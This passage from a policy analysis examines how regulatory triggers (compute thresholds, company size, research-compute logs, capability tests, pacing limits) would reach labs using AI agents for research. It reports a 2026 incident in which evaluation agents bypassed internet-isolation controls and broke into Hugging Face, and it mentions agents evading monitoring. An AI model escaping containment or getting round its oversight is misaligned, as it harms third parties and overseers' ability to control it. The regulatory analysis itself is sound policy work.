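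The state would mostly have depended on the company to classify its own work correctly. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations in internal use. Under SB 1047, a developer of a covered model could not have stopped employees from telling the attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punished them for it, even if the risk came from a model that was not covered. Staff at a company with one covered model could therefore have reported a dangerous research agent trained with half the threshold compute.

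### Is faster research a "critical harm"?

The assessment and the ban both concerned critical harm, which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
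- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Faster AI research is not on SB 1047's list of critical harms. It might make those harms more likely, or leave less time to prevent them, but that doesn't make it a grave harm in itself. If a company's agents doubled the pace of its progress and nothing went wrong, no critical harm would have occurred.

The research could still count if something it produces causes harm, because the definition includes harms that a covered model "materially enabled". Suppose agent A designs model B, which attacks a power grid and does $600 million of damage. Thezvi reads "materially" as requiring a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* similarly expects judges to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. A plausibly materially enabled the harm if it invented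 the method that made B capable of the attack, but not if it only tidied up some of B's training code. B would not have to be a covered model.

A careful developer would therefore have considered what A might help to build. The developer could not have tested B before B existed, but it could have measured A's skill at AI research and decided what checks B would have to pass. Leaving the question to B's own assessment would have been reasonable if B were covered. If B were below the thresholds, the bill would not have required an assessment of B, and the developer would have considered the risk only in A's assessment.

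### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face found that someone had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so we assume here that it was above both measures' thresholds.

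OpenAI was using the models for an evaluation, which SB 1047 exempted from the second-stage duties. The exemption depends on the developer's purpose, so the agents' behavior doesn't affect it. But the evaluation had to be "reasonable", and California could have argued that a test without proper isolation was not. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI could have replied that "reasonable" describes what a developer tests, not how well it contains the test, and that a model's hacking ability is an obvious thing to measure. The bill doesn't settle this, but reading "reasonable" to include containment seems better, since otherwise even a reckless test would be exempt.

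The first-stage duties did not exempt evaluations. OpenAI would already have needed reasonable protections against misuse of the models, a protocol that it followed, and the ability to shut the agents down promptly. A court could have asked whether OpenAI, with that ability, should have taken two and a half days to end an intrusion.

The duty to report safety incidents had no exemption either. A developer had to tell the attorney general about an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. Two of the bill's four kinds of incident apply to in-house research: a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of technical controls. Thezvi says an incident also requires the developer to have failed to take reasonable care, but the bill's definition contains no such condition.

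OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. An incident was reportable only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, and hundreds of agents attacking outside systems are more likely to do enormous damage than the same agents in isolation. Access to five datasets is far less serious than $500 million of damage, and OpenAI could have argued that the break-in only revealed an existing risk, but the state has the better argument.

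The reporting duty might have mattered more for incidents that the public never heard about. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the others may have been too minor to report under SB 1047. The attorney general would have heard about the rest within days, without having to open an investigation.

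A quick report might not have explained why the agents misbehaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

The order had no separate duty to report incidents, but companies had to report red-team results on four subjects, one of which was discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The evaluation tested the models' hacking abilities, so an honest account of it would have had to include the break-in. Because the order set no 72-hour deadline, the government might still have learned of the break-in much later.

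SB 1047's main fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped the assessment and used its agents for research without incident would have faced no such fine, though a court could have ordered it to comply. Theft or harm to property would have been enough for a fine, even if the damage was below $500 million. If OpenAI had violated its first-stage duties and the violation led to the break-in, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute. That is about $13.9 million for 10^26 operations at the earlier price of $139 million.

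California instead sued under its existing unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it has strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

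## What kind of trigger would reach automated research?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend compute thresholds as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, though they consider training compute only a crude guide to risk. A developer can estimate the figure before a run starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts small companies. Crossing it should trigger notice, tests and a risk assessment, and the required safeguards should depend on the results. Heim and Koessler thought the executive order mostly used its threshold this way.

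This answers some of the complaints. A threshold that covers a harmless model hasn't failed, because the tests that follow can show that the model is harmless. It also matters less that an operation count doesn't measure whether a model is good at AI research, since the regulator can ask the company that next. The order didn't require companies to answer that question, but adding it to the list of questions would have fixed that without a new trigger.

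The defense doesn't cover models below the filter's threshold of 10^26 operations, which never reach the tests. These include most of the Claude models of 2026, many distilled successors and nearly every experiment. Heim and Koessler accepted that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and they expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. They also thought a threshold was hard to evade because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, using less compute produces a weaker model. But research agents look for better architectures and algorithms, and the more they succeed, the less safely regulators can assume that these stay fixed.

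### One lab and six triggers

Suppose a lab trains three models a year, each using 5 × 10^25 operations across all training stages, and AI agents do half of its research. Each run takes about 35 million H100-hours, so the three cost about $208 million at $2 an hour. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D computing. At those shares, the lab would spend between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion a year on R&D computing. If it spends $1.5 billion, it can buy 750 million H100-hours.

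None of the lab's models meets a model trigger in the order or SB 1047. Its computing is equivalent to about 86,000 H100 chips running all year, so someone might have had to report a cluster, but not what the lab did with it. Other kinds of trigger would treat the lab differently:

| Trigger | Does it reach the lab? | How automated research could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold of 10^25 operations | Yes | More efficient training takes the models below it |
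| SB 53's wider count, at 10^26 | No | Each model stays below 10^26 even with every stage counted |
| Size of the company | Probably | A smaller company does similar research |
| Total research computing | Yes | The company mislabels its work or uses outside computing |
| Capability test | Depends on the test | The test measures some other skill |
| Measure of the research activity | Depends on the measure | The company chooses a measure that gives a low figure |

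### A lower threshold

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes rules for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The lab meets both the compute and the financial conditions.

The lab would then have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Automated research and development is one of the four risks the report must assess, along with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The report must cover all the models the lab offers to outsiders, plus any "substantially riskier" models it uses internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review. These duties come much closer to covering the lab's research than the order's did. However, the report's summary of capabilities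 could leave out an in-house model that is no riskier than the public ones, even if that model did most of the research.

The lower threshold will erode like the higher one. The lab's models are at five times the threshold. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lab could match them with fewer than 10^25 operations after:

ln 5 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.9 years

That is about 11 months, or about 18 months at a threefold yearly improvement. Anthropic's framework calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, but a single yearly review might be slightly too slow at the faster rate. The framework also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

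A lower threshold would also cover more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 for 10^26. They also considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, which would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. But that threshold would rise as the largest run grew, and reaching automated research calls for a lower one. If the largest run were Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, the same level as the lab's models. A bigger run at another company would then release the lab from its duties, even though its research hadn't changed.

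EconoTimes reports David Sacks's objection that a threshold of 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models and would impose costs on smaller developers, which could give better-funded labs an edge. He has a point if compute is the only test, since 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million on H100 chips at $2 an hour. But Anthropic's framework also has the revenue or spending test, which exempts a startup that trains one such model. Companies just above the line have the most reason to complain, because they would pay for the same reports and evaluators as competitors many times their size.

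Sacks has also called the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in November "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that a large company is asking for rules that will hold back its rivals. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation draws this accusation. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but the lower threshold would also add to its own duties by covering any of its models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that he would prefer to leave safety to the developers, and he described public fear of AI as "becoming a panic". With no trigger, the government would learn about the lab's research only if the lab chose to disclose it.

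### A wider count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This settles whether the stages should be added together. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

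Counting every stage of training would not bring the lab's models over the 10^26 threshold, because the figure of 5 × 10^25 operations already includes every stage. The wider count would catch the lab only if it kept training the same weights. If it added 2 × 10^25 operations to make each new version, the fourth version would total 1.1 × 10^26. The count would restart if the lab started again from random weights.

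Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that regulators can't keep measuring models that many other companies fine-tune. The second argument has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown. The third hardly applies within a single lab, which does all the training itself and knows how much compute it used. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, which is a good reason to count more than pre-training.

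SB 53 also addresses the risks of internal use more directly than the order or SB 1047 did. If the developer of a model above the threshold has annual revenue of more than $500 million, it must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These duties cover an agent that edits the code for its own monitoring.

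But SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the lab has no such duty for its agents. Even above the threshold, the duty concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Faster research isn't in itself such a harm, as was also true under SB 1047.

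California could also count other computing, such as that used to generate synthetic data, as the European Union does. A model at the lab would reach 10^26 operations only if the additional computing equaled all of the lab's existing training. Including the agents' inference might add enough, but a model could then become covered long after its training ended.

### The size of the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that lawmakers should regulate the largest AI developers as companies rather than regulate individual models. They suggested a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

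A trigger of this kind avoids most of the arithmetic about models. If the lab meets it, the rules can reach every model, experiment and agent the lab has, whether or not a successor is a copy of its teacher or 20 runs count as one model. It is also less likely to stop covering a lab as algorithms improve. Suppose the lab finds a method that lets it train each model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and it spends the savings on more experiments. A test of spending alone would still cover the lab, but Anthropic's framework no longer would, because it requires both a large company and a model above 10^25 operations.

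Setting the amount is harder. A lab with these three models could spend anywhere from $0.9 billion to $2.2 billion on computing, so computing costs alone might not put it over a $1 billion threshold. Adding salaries probably would, even at the low end. But a lab that trained one such model a year instead of three, with everything else in proportion, would spend roughly $300 million to $700 million on computing and might not be covered, even though its agents could be just as good.

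Spending is also a poor measure of danger. A carmaker could spend $1 billion a year on software for self-driving cars, which is AI research by most definitions, and have nothing resembling a research agent. This is presumably why Anthropic kept a compute condition as well. Including the carmaker by mistake would do little harm, because a regulator could exempt it after a short questionnaire. Leaving out a capable lab is worse, because the government may never discover the mistake. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries, so the rule would have to add up the spending of affiliated companies, as SB 53 does with revenue.

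### Total research computing

A regulator could instead measure the computing that goes into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies account for all the computing they use, in chip-hours. Each company would log every job. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which code and data it used, and which agent, if any, started it. The company would sort the hours into "capabilities" work and everything else and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

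Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and the inference that supports either, so the agents' own inference and small experiments both count. The lab's three final runs take about 104 million of its 750 million H100-hours. A threshold applied to each model would not count the other 646 million. Even at 10% of maximum speed, the chips would perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations in those hours. Because the log records which jobs an agent started, a regulator could work out how much of this computation the agents were directing.

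The same log could support a limit on capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, this work takes 66% of computing at a company that isn't slowing down and 20% at a company that is, with 51% of the second company's computing going to customers. A limit on the share alone would soon stop restraining a fast-growing company. If total computing grows fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending has, 20% of the new total is 80% of the old one, more than the 66% used before the limit. A limit in chip-hours avoids this problem but would have to account for chips getting faster. Dean and Larsen would convert different chips into a common unit.

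The weak point is the definition of capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen concede is hard to make crisp. The two kinds of gaming that worry them most are labeling capabilities work as something else, such as safety research, and using computing outside the company. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. Dean and Larsen would have the company's published report describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled at random in proportion to the computing they use, so that outsiders could see what the company put in that category.

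Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some work that doesn't speed up AI than miss work that does. They note that the simplest robust rule is to count everything an AI company does, but they exempt some activities, partly so that a company under a limit can use its remaining computing for safety. They also ignore work that uses little computing. This is reasonable for most experiments, but it could miss an agent that has one very good idea without using much computing.

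Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of the lab's research computing, the error is 45 million H100-hours. One of the lab's final training runs takes 35 million, so the lab could hide the training of a new model within the margin of error. An error that large is tolerable in a reporting rule, which only needs to show roughly how much research is going on, but it would be a serious gap in a strict limit.

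Keeping this log would take a company much more work than adding up the operations in one training run. The log would have to cover customers' use too, and record whether the company later trains on the result of each customer request. It would also include transcripts, except where the company has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

### Tests of capability

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), tells agencies to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to be a "covered frontier model", and the order does not use an operation count.

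Testing whether a model can break into computers closes the efficiency gap, because a model with that ability gets the same score whether it took 10^27 operations to train or 10^24. Distillation doesn't help a developer avoid the trigger either. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it leaves developers less sure whether their models meet the trigger. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

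The lab might be covered by accident, since agents that write research software well are often good at finding flaws in software. But a model could be excellent at designing training methods and score poorly at hacking. The order's framework is also voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. If the lab keeps its best agent to itself, there is no release date from which to count back the 30 days. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

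The government could build a similar benchmark for AI research. A single score might not describe an agent well, because agents that are good at checking on training runs fail most complex coding tasks for inference systems. Heim and Koessler object that capability tests come too late to serve as a first filter, since nobody can test a model before it exists. This objection is weaker for automated research, because the lab already has the agent that will design the next model and could test it before giving it the job.

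A trigger could also use pretraining loss, the model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. Loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same. For that reason, one METR employee whose post appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought it was much better than compute alone, but wasn't sure it was the right measure. Efficient training would no longer hide the lab from a trigger based on loss.

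Kaplan replied that loss is a good research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out:

- Loss doesn't register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable on Anthropic's index.
- A developer can change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
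- Companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

On the last point, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The first drawback is the most damaging for a rule about research agents, because much of an agent's usefulness in a lab comes from reinforcement learning. The lab could stay at the permitted loss and keep improving its agents.

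### Measuring the research itself

Kaplan would therefore track not only loss but also a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last one measures automated research directly. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its risk-assessment staff so they can verify the figures it publishes about its own research.

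Suppose a law applied to any company whose AI agents do at least half of its research. It would cover the lab if everyone agreed on how to measure that share. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in May 2026, used about 12% of AI R&D computing in one week of July, and led about 26% of R&D work in August. Anthropic would have been well above the threshold by the first measure and well below it by the other two. The company could also keep its share down by having a person approve more of the agents' decisions, which might change work from AI-led to AI-assisted with little effect on the research.

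A trigger based on the pace of progress doesn't require anyone to determine how much each contributor added. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind, for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

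Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other about the company's research as a whole. A law triggered when a particular model doubled the pace would not yet apply to Anthropic, but one triggered when the company as a whole did so would. The second version makes more sense for the lab, whose agents may be several models working together. It would probably also cover some acceleration with other causes, such as a larger research budget, but a government would want to know about that too.

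Measuring the pace takes a lot of access. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite unsure how to interpret much of the evidence in METR's assessment. Anthropic said its redactions from the published version were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That worry is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a lab became faster would help its competitors do the same. A law could require the lab to give the evidence to a government agency in confidence, as the Biden order did with its reports. The public would then have to trust the agency's interpretation of evidence that even experts find ambiguous.

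Amodei's proposal needs less measurement because it regulates one step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this "speed limit" among Amodei's five principles for legislation. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

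The lab finishes a model about every 122 days. If each counted as much stronger than the last, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research for 11% of that time, a 60-day wait for 49%, and a 90-day wait for 74%. The agents would keep working in the meantime, using the previous model, so the wait would slow the lab only to the extent that the new model was better.

Such a rule still needs a test for "much stronger", and Kaplan's measures of capability could help provide one. It also needs a date on which training ends. The lab now has three such dates a year. If it instead updated its agents' weights every night with the day's work, no single update would make a much stronger model, and the waiting period might never begin.
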